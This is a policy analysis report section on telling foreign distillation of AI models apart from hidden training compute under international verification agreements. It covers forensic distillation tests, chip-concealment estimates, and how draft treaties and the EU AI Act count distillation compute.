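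Later work found exceptions to this condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small Pythia models on numbers generated by teachers with a favourite animal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference for that animal than any control student, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both initial parameters and the order of their training data, only 19% did, typically by 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

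*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Tang and colleagues also observed it with full fine-tuning, so a developer can't be sure of avoiding it by using full fine-tuning instead. Even so, a quirk that shows up weakly in one student model out of five or seven would be poor evidence that a developer had distilled from a given teacher, and its absence would be little evidence that the developer hadn't.

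### How the tests compare

| Test | Access to the suspect | Help from the teacher's owner | Size of students | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model (Rawat and colleagues) | Token probabilities, plus those of an earlier version | None if full reasoning is public | 1.5 to 70 billion parameters | 13 of 19 detected; 0 to 5 of 19 false positives |
| Shadow models (Chen and Du) | Token probabilities or predicted tokens | Logs of the suspect's queries | 3 billion | All detected; false positive rate about 2% |
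| Token Probability Deviation (Zhang and colleagues) | Token probabilities | None if the auditor has a list of likely questions | 7 to 32 billion | At best, 47% of questions at a 1% false positive rate |
| Watermark, open model (Sander and colleagues) | Weights | Watermark and key | 7 billion | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% of the data marked |
| Watermark, text only (Chang and colleagues) | Text | Watermark and key | 0.1 to 8.2 billion | 45% to 79% detected at a 0.1% false positive rate |

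None of these papers establishes error rates for a frontier-sized student. The largest student with a known teacher is the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, and it is about a tenth of V3's total size. The text-only tests used models that the researchers ran themselves, so the tests' performance on a closed commercial service is also unproven.

Nearly all the students had a single teacher. Rawat and colleagues found a teacher's signal in one coding model trained on data from several teachers, but they did not measure error rates for such cases. They also leave open which model their method would identify if one teacher wrote the text and another rewrote it.

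Heavy reinforcement learning after distillation is another untested case. Chang and colleagues could still detect the watermark after reinforcement learning, but those runs changed the students' accuracy by less than three percentage points. By comparison, the run that produced R1-Zero raised the model's AIME score by 62 points.

A positive result shows that the suspect's training included the teacher's outputs, by whatever route, but doesn't measure how much capability the student gained. Rawat and colleagues could identify the teacher after a student had trained on just 32 examples. Their stricter test detected a student whose MATH-500 score had risen by four points, but missed at least one that had gained six or more.

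## Deciding between distillation and hidden compute

Foreign distillation can produce more capability than known compute explains, which can send inspectors looking for hidden chips that don't exist. It can also lead them to miss chips that do exist, if they accept distillation as the explanation and stop looking. Good evidence of distillation therefore doesn't rule out hidden compute, which an analyst still has to assess separately.

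### A false alarm and a missed violation

Two hypothetical states are under an agreement that requires them to declare their training runs. Each declares a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as large as Kimi K2.5's, but has a model whose capability would normally take three times as much compute (an excess of three). The difference is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

State A's developer has no hidden chips. It bought 20 billion tokens of an American model's reasoning traces from a reseller and fine-tuned its own model on them, which added less than 0.1% to its compute. The verifier mistakes the gains from this mimicking for signs of a secret data centre and demands access to warehouses and a military base. Inspectors find nothing, State A accuses them of spying, and the verifier has more trouble arranging its next inspection.

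State B's developer bought the same traces, but it also ran 3,500 undeclared H100s for a hundred days. When the verifier asks about the excess capability, the developer hands over the reseller's invoices and the traces. These records are genuine, so the verifier closes the case and misses the violation that the distillation masked. Until somebody finds the chips, the verifier has the same evidence about both states.

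State B's combination is plausible because developing a student model still takes a lot of compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that Chinese developers need a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively. Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives an idea of how much work a student model's developer still has to do. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine specialist models in-house, merged them into one, and created 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual machines where a model can safely run code) for training and evaluation.

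If we guess that each sandbox held one training attempt of 50,000 tokens, K3's reinforcement learning took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 8 operations per active parameter per token. That is more than half the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. Foreign traces can't replace a reinforcement learning run of this size, so a developer that has collected good traces has a reason to want more chips, and hidden chips make the traces more useful.

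A state with hidden chips might also encourage the distillation explanation. Breaking a foreign company's terms of service is a much smaller offence than breaking a treaty, so confessing to distillation would be a way to end an investigation with little penalty. The state could even have distilled a foreign model and only exaggerated how much it helped.

The Chinese government has so far rejected the accusations of distillation. But its Commerce Ministry has defended distillation as a neutral technique, which would make a later admission less embarrassing if an agreement on compute made one useful. Accusers who support export controls can also help mask hidden compute, because they have their own reasons to prefer distillation as the explanation.

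### How proof of distillation changes the odds

Suppose an analyst initially assigns a 10% chance that a state has hidden compute and a 50% chance that its developer distilled a foreign model, and treats the two as independent. The chance of seeing excess capability is 90% if at least one is true and 10% if neither is, because better algorithms or inflated test scores can also produce an excess. All probabilities in this example are illustrative.

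| Case | Chance before the test | Chance of an excess | Product | Chance after seeing the excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 0.1 | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| Distillation only | 45% | 0.9 | 40.5% | 75% |
| Hidden compute only | 5% | 0.9 | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| Both | 5% | 0.9 | 4.5% | 8.3% |

The products add up to 54%, and dividing each one by this total gives the last column. The two cases with hidden compute together make up about 17%, up from 10%. The excess is therefore some evidence of hidden compute, but distillation is a much more likely cause because it was more common to begin with.

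If the analyst then proves that distillation took place, only two cases remain, and the chance of hidden compute is 4.5 / (40.5 + 4.5), or 10%. If the analyst rules distillation out, the chance is 4.5 / (4.5 + 4.5), or 50%.

If distillation is proven, the model's excess capability is no longer evidence of hidden compute, but the state could still have some. The analyst's probability of hidden compute returns to the 10% they started with, as if nobody had tested the model. Any other evidence, such as a suspicious chip purchase, counts as much as it did before.

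Evidence of distillation is rarely conclusive in practice. In this example, the chance of hidden compute is 0.5 − 0.4d, where d is the chance that distillation took place. Given the excess capability, d is 83%. If access records and a forensic test raise d to 95%, the chance of hidden compute falls from 17% to 12%.

Assuming that distillation and hidden compute are independent probably makes proof of distillation look more reassuring than it is. A developer short of chips has a motive both to distil and to obtain chips secretly, and one that ignores a provider's terms may ignore other rules too. Suppose 15% of distillers have hidden compute, compared with 5% of other developers. The overall chance of hidden compute is still 10%, and the unexpected capability still raises it to about 17%, but proof of distillation lowers it only to 15%. However, if developers distil because they have failed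 to get chips, distillers could be less likely than other developers to have hidden compute.

A state's confession to distillation should be treated differently from a provider's logs, because the state chooses whether to confess. Suppose that, among states with unexpectedly capable models, those with hidden chips claim distillation 80% of the time and the others 30% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. The claim would then multiply the odds of hidden compute by 2.7, raising the probability from 17% to 35%. A verifier should therefore ask for records that the state couldn't easily have prepared for the occasion, and check them against the foreign provider's records.

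### When the excess is larger than distillation could supply

Proven distillation is much less reassuring if it couldn't have produced an excess of the observed size. The best evidence suggests distillation saves a factor of two to six across a broad range of skills. Suppose a model shows a broad excess of a factor of ten or more. Assume the probability of such an excess is 0.5 if hidden compute is present, 0.05 if there was only distillation, and 0.01 if there was neither. The starting probabilities are the same as before.

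| What the analyst knows about distillation | Chance of hidden compute, modest excess | Chance of hidden compute, excess of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the excess itself | 17% | 65% |
| It took place | 10% | 53% |
| It did not take place | 50% | 85% |

Even if distillation is proved, hidden compute is now slightly more likely than not. This result depends heavily on the chance that distillation alone could produce such a large excess. If that chance were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the probability of hidden compute would be 22% once distillation was proved.

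Measurement error also matters. When the range is as wide as Kimi K2.5's, from 0.5 to 13, a single high estimate shouldn't count as an excess of ten until private tests and a more reliable reference figure confirm it.

### Observations that separate distillation from hidden compute

Several other observations can help distinguish the two explanations, though each has a weakness.

| Observation | Favours distillation | Favours hidden compute | Main weakness |
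|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the excess | Up to about six | Ten or more | Estimates of both the excess and the saving are rough |
| Capability relative to available teachers | Below the best one | Above all of them | Good filtering and reinforcement learning can take a student past its teachers |
| Breadth of the gains | Mainly skills that teachers demonstrate freely | Similar gains in most skills | Developers with few chips also concentrate on a few skills |
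| Time since the teacher's release | Gains follow within months | Gains come before any suitable teacher | Developers also copy published methods, and some may get early access |
| Progress after a provider cuts access or hides reasoning traces | Slows down | Continues | Developers have stored transcripts and other teachers |

A student that outperforms every accessible teacher must have learned something by another route, but that route may not involve hidden chips. In July 2026, scaling01 placed K3 level with Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model, at writing fast programs for AI chips. K3 also led every other model, including Fable, on a public test of web page design. Software can time programs automatically, so Moonshot could have used reinforcement learning on declared chips to make K3 better at writing fast ones. The analyst would have to ask how much compute that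 training took and whether Moonshot declared it.

scaling01 suggests testing how broad Chinese models' capabilities are by including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. US developers block many answers on these subjects, so a student model can't easily learn the skills from their models. A model whose progress came from distillation should therefore be weaker in these areas than in ordinary programming, while extra compute should help with both.

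Z.ai's GLM-5.2 fits the pattern expected from distillation. It came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on Z.ai's own coding tests but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks. Tuning the model to coding benchmarks could produce the same gap, as scaling01 acknowledges.

K3's results are harder to interpret. arxiviq's *Kimi K3* relays Moonshot's finding that the model discovered 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software but failed to produce working exploits in 75% of tests that required taking control of an operating system's core. Such exploits are difficult for any model, so an analyst would need to run the same tests on American models with their safeguards off.

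The tests also have to be hard enough to reveal a gap between stronger and weaker models. When Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones.

A change in the pace of progress can also reveal when distillation began to matter. scaling01 looked for an unnatural acceleration in Artificial Analysis's index and found that the Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot's campaign started shortly before then, and DeepSeek's almost a year before. scaling01 puts little weight on the estimate, partly because it concentrates on the two fastest-growing Chinese developers and because catching up is easier than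 leading. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no similar acceleration.

Cutting off a teacher would be a better experiment if the cut were complete and lasted long enough. The United States accidentally ran something like this experiment when it placed export controls on Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1. But 19 days is too short to slow a developer noticeably, particularly when Claude Opus and OpenAI's models remained available. A useful test would need several months without access to any leading foreign model and with no change in chip supply.

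### Could Kimi K3 have learned from Claude Fable 5?

The K3 accusation is a good case for the timing test because the dates are close together and mostly undisputed. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Moonshot launched K3 37 days later, on July 16. The agencies' September advisory says Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable to train K3, an accusation Michael Kratsios of the White House had made on July 22.

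*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a post in which Moonshot employee Randy Xian ridiculed the claim. Xian counted from July 1 to July 15 and joked that Moonshot had trained a new frontier model in 15 days. He left out the first three days after Fable's release, when customers could also use it. Fable was therefore available on about 18 of the 37 days before K3's launch.

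Xian's joke is an argument against the idea that Fable accounts for all of K3. The agencies' claim is weaker, since a developer can add a teacher's data late in training. Its plausibility depends on the order of the training stages. *Kimi K3*, a set of notes by Diogenes / Oratis on Moonshot's technical report, describes pre-training in four steps with increasingly long texts, followed by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for the nine specialists, and finally the merging of the specialists.

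**Pre-training.** The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's report, gives 104 billion active parameters. *Kimi K2* (2025), its report on an earlier model, gives 15.5 trillion training tokens. If K3 used the same number of tokens, its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Finishing that in 37 days would have required 7,600 H100s at 40% utilization and left no time for anything else. Leaving three weeks for post-training would have required about 17,500. Moonshot almost certainly started much earlier, before any outsider could have collected text from Fable. Fable could have shaped most of K3's pre-training only if Moonshot had a very large cluster.

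Moonshot could have added text from Fable to the last stage of pre-training if that stage was still running in mid-June. It would have had little time to clean the data in the three days before the suspension.

**Supervised fine-tuning** fits easily. Anthropic's September count for Moonshot works out at about 250,000 exchanges with Claude a day. Three days at that rate would give 750,000 exchanges, or 0.75 to 7.5 billion tokens at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek's dataset for R1 and the models distilled from it had 4.3 billion. Training K3 on 7.5 billion tokens for one pass would take a little over three hours on 1,000 H100s.

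Moonshot could have used text from June to give the specialists a better starting point and still had 34 days for reinforcement learning and merging. In July, it could have used Fable to grade the specialists' answers or provide examples for problems they kept failing. Repeating the whole process with data collected after July 1 would have been very difficult.

**Merging.** The specialists themselves are the teachers in this stage, so Fable could have contributed only through them.

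The three days in June, which Xian left out, were therefore probably more valuable to a distiller than the 15 in July. But to use them, Moonshot would have needed its accounts and prompts ready on the day Fable was released. That is feasible, given how quickly MiniMax allegedly switched to a new Claude model.

The estimate of 750,000 exchanges is an upper limit, because the requests that Moonshot allegedly relayed went mostly to Opus models. Some of the July data might not have come from Fable. Fable's new safety filter blocks some harmless coding and debugging requests, and Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a developer collecting coding examples would have received some Opus answers.

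Opus is more likely than Fable to have been the main teacher. Moonshot could have used Opus 4.8 for up to 49 days before K3's launch, and earlier versions of Opus for longer. K3's Claude-like prose could have come from either model.

Moonshot may also have continued training after the launch. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the weights by July 27 and two lower-effort modes in later updates. Tests on the downloaded weights could therefore reflect up to 11 more days of exposure to Fable. An analyst studying the model launched on July 16 should use outputs saved at the time.

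### How much of K3 Fable needs to explain

K3 surprised people more than its overall capability justifies. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. But K3 didn't reach that level overall. Moonshot concedes in its report that K3 trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and scaling01's provisional index score for K3 is 155.5, compared with 160 for Fable. Scaling01's trend line has Chinese models reaching 161, the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, in March 2027, so the analysts may still be right.

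In *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that K3 is exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. He thinks distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, clearly contributed but is far from the whole explanation, and that K3's practical performance may be about what one would expect from a 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi model.

Moonshot's figures support this. K3 has 3.2 times as many active parameters as K2, and Moonshot says its new methods get about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute. Together, with equal training data, these are worth about eight times K2's compute. The 2.5 figure includes better data as well as better architecture, so text from older foreign models may account for part of it. Fable can't account for much of it, because the scaling comparison concerns pre-training.

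Moonshot could test the Fable accusation without publishing its training data. Developers save copies of a model during training, and a neutral examiner could compare a copy from before June 9 with the finished model. The difference in capability would be an upper limit on Fable's contribution, because Moonshot's own reinforcement learning also took place in those weeks. The earlier copy would also be a good reference model for the statistical test by Rawat and colleagues. The examiner would have to verify the copy's date, for example from a storage provider's records.

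It remains unclear whether Moonshot had hidden compute. If K3 is on trend for Chinese models, it adds little new evidence of hidden chips, but distillation and hidden chips at several companies may both have contributed to that trend.

### How many chips a developer could hide

Evidence about chips can separate the two explanations more directly than evidence about models. The next table shows how many hidden H100s would account for various levels of excess, starting from Kimi K2.5's declared 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimates are based on 40% utilization, about one kilowatt per chip, and no compute spent on experiments.

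| Excess | H100s for 100 days | H100s for 300 days | Power needed for the 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,700 | 560 | 1.7 MW |
| 3 | 3,400 | 1,100 | 3.4 MW |
| 6.6 | 9,400 | 3,100 | 9.4 MW |
| 13 | 20,000 | 6,700 | 20 MW |

The cluster needed to explain an excess of three is much smaller than the size satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. Large data centres have distinctive arrays of cooling towers, but a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

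A developer can also use fewer chips by running them for longer. Even an excess of 13 would require fewer than 7,000 chips over a 300-day run, although few developers would want to wait that long in a fast-moving market.

A search that finds nothing is therefore stronger evidence against hidden compute when the excess is large. Suppose, again for illustration, that a search would find the cluster behind a modest excess 10% of the time and the cluster behind an excess of ten or more 90% of the time. An empty search would lower the chance of hidden compute only from 17% to 15% for the modest excess, but from 65% to 16% for the larger one. The evidence in the larger case would be much weaker if the cluster were deliberately concealed or the run were longer.

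Sales and ownership records give a looser limit. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures, which trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China without linking them to particular companies. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

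A million chips would need about 1,000 megawatts, so nobody could realistically hide them all at one site. Koopmanschap and Barten's range of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents for concealed sites is more useful, although they consider 100,000 difficult to hide. Running 100,000 H100s for a hundred days would provide 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute.

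The 3,400 chips that would explain an excess of three are only 0.3% of those that Epoch AI attributes to China without naming a company. Ownership records are far too incomplete to rule out a hidden cluster of that size, but the gaps aren't evidence of one, because small companies that publish nothing may be using the untraced chips for ordinary work.

The limit of 10,000 H100s for satellite detection comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates also leave out consumer graphics cards, which might add to the compute a determined developer could use.

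### Smuggling and overseas rental

Reports about particular companies are more informative than global totals, although most come from parties with an interest in export controls. Anthropic's *2028* collects several of them:

- US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced US chips to China.
- US government and media reports say that DeepSeek trained its latest model, as of May 2026, on chips that American companies may not sell to China.
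- The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted US chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

The Supermicro case involves an alleged $2.5 billion in servers. Patel and colleagues' estimate for DeepSeek's fleet implies server spending of $32,000 per chip. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 78,000 Hopper chips, or fewer chips of a newer, more expensive generation. That is more than 20 times the cluster needed to explain an excess of three. But the case is a criminal charge, not a conviction, and the total doesn't show which developers used the servers.

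Anthropic cites other people's findings about DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance to argue for tighter controls. It attributes the Chinese companies' progress to a combination of talent, evasion of chip controls and distillation, so it doesn't treat distillation as an alternative to undisclosed compute.

The White House made both accusations against Moonshot together. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports Kratsios's claim that the company acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars sales of these chips to Chinese companies. The statement gives no dates or number of chips, and the word "likely" leaves open what Moonshot used them for. Without those details, nobody can calculate whether the chips would account for any of K3's performance.

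The accused companies' public replies deal mostly with distillation. Xian's joke about Fable answers that charge but doesn't address the GB300s. China's Foreign Ministry and Commerce Ministry were also responding to accusations of distillation when they called the US claims unfounded. DeepSeek's published account of V3 conflicts with suspicions of smuggling, because it lists only export-compliant H800s. But V3 is from 2024, and the report that Anthropic cites concerns a later model.

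According to genaiassembling, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers after K3's launch because it was short of compute. This is slight evidence against a large hidden stockpile, since a company with many spare chips would presumably have used them to serve paying customers. However, Moonshot might reserve hidden chips for training, or avoid using them for a public service that could expose them.

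Smuggled chips and hidden compute overlap only partly. A developer could declare a run on smuggled chips to a verifier who asks only about compute, or fail to declare a run on chips it bought legally. Smuggling still makes concealment more likely, because an honest declaration could expose the supplier.

Renting chips overseas is the explanation most like foreign distillation. In both cases, a Chinese company pays a foreign one and the compute appears in another country's account. As of May 2026, US export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so Alibaba and ByteDance could rent restricted chips abroad without breaking it. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed it by May. A training run on rented chips is hidden compute if the developer had to disclose it to a verifier and did not, even if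 export law allows the rental.

Satellites are of limited help in detecting rented compute, because they can show a data centre in Thailand but not who is using it. The host company's contracts and logs would show how many GB300s Moonshot used, when and for how long. Those records could settle the question about chips, whatever a forensic test showed about distillation from Claude. If the logs showed 10²⁵ FLOP of training in the months before K3's launch, the analyst could add that figure to the declared total and recalculate the excess.

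## Counting distillation in declarations and compute limits

A verifier can add rented compute to a developer's declared total once the host company shares its logs. Text generated by a teacher model is harder to account for, because compute limits usually count the operations that change a model's own parameters, and a student model needs few of those to learn from its teacher.

### How a distillation run fits under a limit

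The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed in November 2025 sets exact limits that anyone can check a distillation run against. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers must report any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, and both US and Chinese inspectors must approve it. The agreement also bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, including any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Runs below 10²² FLOP need neither a report nor approval.

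DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student of R1 would have been far below the reporting line. One pass through 4 billion tokens takes:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is a thirteenth of 10²². The table repeats the calculation for other models. MiniMax's M2 has 10 billion active parameters. The figure of 100 billion tokens is within the range estimated earlier for the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. The figure for Kimi K3 is the upper estimate of what Moonshot could have collected from Claude Fable 5 in June.

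| Student | Active parameters | Tokens trained on | Student's compute | Compared with 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, one pass | 32 billion | 4 billion | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 13 times below |
| Qwen 32B, three passes through 4.3 billion tokens | 32 billion | 13 billion | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 4 times below |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 7.5 billion | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 2.1 times below |
| MiniMax M2 | 10 billion | 100 billion | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 1.7 times below |
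| The smaller DeepSeek-V4 | 13 billion | 100 billion | 7.8 × 10²¹ | 1.3 times below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 325 billion | 7.2 × 10²² | 7 times above |

Only the last run would need approval, and even that run is below the limit above which post-training is banned. The agreement's definitions also leave open whether successive runs on the same model are counted together. If they aren't, a developer could split V3's 325 billion tokens among eight runs and report none of them.

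The smallest runs don't need monitored chips. The agreement lets owners keep clusters of up to 16 H100s outside declared facilities, and Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP. At that speed, one pass for the 32-billion-parameter student takes about 13 hours. Muennighoff and colleagues used 16 H100s to train s1.

Scher and colleagues chose 10²² FLOP partly because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless, but that reasoning applies to models trained from scratch. A fine-tuned student also has whatever its base model learned from a much larger run, so the size of the fine-tuning run poorly predicts the finished model's capabilities.

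### The teacher's share

The teacher's provider also spends compute, about 2 × parameters × tokens. US companies don't publish the sizes of their models, so suppose the teacher has 100 billion active parameters. Writing 100 billion tokens then takes:

2 × (100 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁹) = 2 × 10²² FLOP

This is more than three times the compute used to train an M2-sized student on the text, and twice the agreement's reporting threshold. If the developer keeps only a quarter of the answers, the teacher has to generate four times as much text.

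None of this compute appears in the student's country. It doesn't count as training in the teacher's country either, because the agreement defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters, and answering questions doesn't change them. An inspector at the American data centre would see a commercial model serving customers, which the agreement allows.

### What the draft agreement says about teachers

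The agreement's text doesn't mention distillation. The closest reference is a definition that lists "data generation" among the methods used to create frontier models. Developers may use only approved methods in runs above 10²² FLOP, so the agreement's technical body could prohibit training on another model's outputs in those runs by leaving it off the approved list, but this wouldn't affect the smaller runs in the table.

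MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* confirms that people could keep using existing models that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so these models would remain available as teachers. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 such models as of mid-2025, and consider it infeasible to stop people from using those with published weights. A comment in the agreement's notes suggests that signatories could, if necessary, ban countries outside the agreement from using their models through APIs, which would directly affect foreign distillation. Developers in signatory countries would keep their access.

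This matters less for MIRI's main goal of preventing superintelligence, because a student that learns from a 2025 model mostly gets abilities that already exist. But distillation does weaken the limit on new models. If it reduces the compute needed by a factor of two to six, a run just under 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would otherwise take 2 to 6 × 10²⁴. That saving is equivalent to 8 to 20 months of algorithmic progress at a threefold yearly rate. MIRI set the limit low partly to allow for progress during the one or two years it expects between its proposal and the agreement taking effect. Distillation could use up much of that margin.

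A new model trained at this scale would at least be subject to inspection. Above 10²² FLOP, developers must give inspectors supervised access to all their training data and code, and to saved copies of the model on request. Inspectors could find the teacher's text in the training data if they knew how to recognize it.

Distillation would also complicate a proposed check on the agreement's research restrictions. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests testing models for unexplained capability gains, reasoning that an improvement under a halt means somebody has made progress on compute, data or algorithms. A small model fine-tuned on an old model's answers would show such a gain even if nobody had broken the limits. Scher accepts that test results can't be definitive and can only justify further investigation.

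### How European rules count a teacher

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and meet other requirements. The Act's recitals count the compute used to generate synthetic data toward this total. On 18 July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines on how to apply these rules (European Commission, 2025; CADE, *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*).

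According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the EU guidelines require developers to count compute that contributes directly to changes in a model's parameters, including compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that for distilled versions of larger models, the original model's compute counts as well as the compute used for the distillation.

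These two rules can give very different totals. Suppose, for illustration, that Kimi K2.5 had been trained on 100 billion tokens of GPT-5's text and that GPT-5 has 100 billion active parameters. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of the two models' training compute.

| What the total includes | Total | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The same, plus writing the teacher's text | 5.82 × 10²⁴ | No |
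| The same, plus training the teacher | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

Counting only the compute used to generate the text hardly changes the total. Adding the compute used to train the teacher raises it twelvefold, but the result is a poor measure of the student, because a developer that bought a thousand answers would get the same total as one that bought ten million.

It is also unclear whether the second rule covers foreign distillation. The rule works for a company that shrinks its own large model, because the company knows how much compute the original took. Moonshot couldn't look up GPT-5's compute, and a model that Moonshot pre-trained itself isn't obviously a "variant" of GPT-5. Even the generation rule is hard to follow when another company runs the teacher and keeps its size secret. Developers can also object that much synthetic text never reaches the final training mixture, so they would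 be counting compute spent on text the model never trained on.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends checking developers' reports against two separate estimates of training compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's size and data. It also recommends investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. Comparing the two estimates can expose a false report about the student's own training, but not an omitted teacher, because both estimates would correctly show a small run. The performance check would flag both distilled students and models with hidden compute, so regulators would need information about teachers to tell them apart.

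### Lower limits for distilled models

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat distillation as one of several ways to build a more capable model without crossing a legal threshold. They wrote before the Commission's guidelines came out and found that the AI Act didn't address distillation. In one of their examples, a developer trains a large teacher, never releases it, and sells only a student that falls below the threshold, so a regulator who checks only products on the market would miss the teacher.

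Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to stop distilled models from avoiding compute thresholds. Regulators could apply the rules to any student model whose teacher exceeds the threshold, or they could lower the threshold for student models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation cuts compute by up to tenfold, so the second option could lower the EU threshold for distilled models from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

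The tenfold figure is probably too high for broad capabilities. Much of the evidence for it is about model size, and a smaller student isn't necessarily as capable as its teacher. Microsoft's Orca, for example, learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and took a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. The paper also cites roughly tenfold reductions in compute for reinforcement learning agents that learn from earlier agents, but that is a different setting from language models. In its one direct comparison of language models at equal performance, distillation cut compute by 60%, or a factor of 2.5, which is near the low end of the two-to-sixfold range from other experiments.

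A lower threshold for distilled models can be applied without knowing the teacher's compute, but it is hard to decide which models it should cover. Interconnects calls synthetic data arguably the most useful method AI researchers have for improving models day to day, so the lower threshold would apply to nearly every developer and become the general one. It would still not catch every distilled model. A tenth of the draft agreement's reporting threshold is 10²¹ FLOP, and a single training pass for R1's 32-billion-parameter student takes less than that.

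Treating distillation as fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem either. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They derive this threshold from a scaling law in which a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The smallest reduction in loss they can distinguish from noise is about 2%, which requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times as much compute. They round this 14.4% increase up to 15%. But the scaling law describes ordinary training text, and a strong teacher's reasoning traces improve a model far more per token. Training V3 on 325 billion tokens would take only 2% of its original compute, and seven GPU-hours were enough to nearly double s1's score on AIME.

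The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, included distilled models in its definition of a frontier model. A distilled model, or student, would count if it cost more than $5 million and its teacher had taken more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took enough compute to qualify as such a teacher, but that o1 and GPT-5 did not. The cost condition would also exclude a student if only its fine-tuning counted, since one pass through R1's examples costs about $1,000 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments modelled on a Californian law. That law defines frontier models by compute and doesn't mention distillation, so the distillation clause may not have survived.

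### What a declaration should include

A declaration would be more useful if it reported the student's own compute as usual and separately listed what the developer took from other models. A verifier could then judge whether those sources could plausibly explain the student's unexpected capability. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's wouldn't show how much the student gained.

The reporting duty should apply to the model rather than to each run, because many distillation runs are too small to report. For example, any model whose total training compute exceeds 10²² FLOP could need a full history that includes every later fine-tuning run.

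| Item | Cost to the developer | What it exposes | How a developer could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers: names, versions and dates of use | Very low | Possible breaches of contract | Omit a teacher, or name one that contributed little |
| Tokens obtained, kept and used in training | Low with good logs, high for old datasets | The scale of the effort | Change the totals, or buy text and never train on it |
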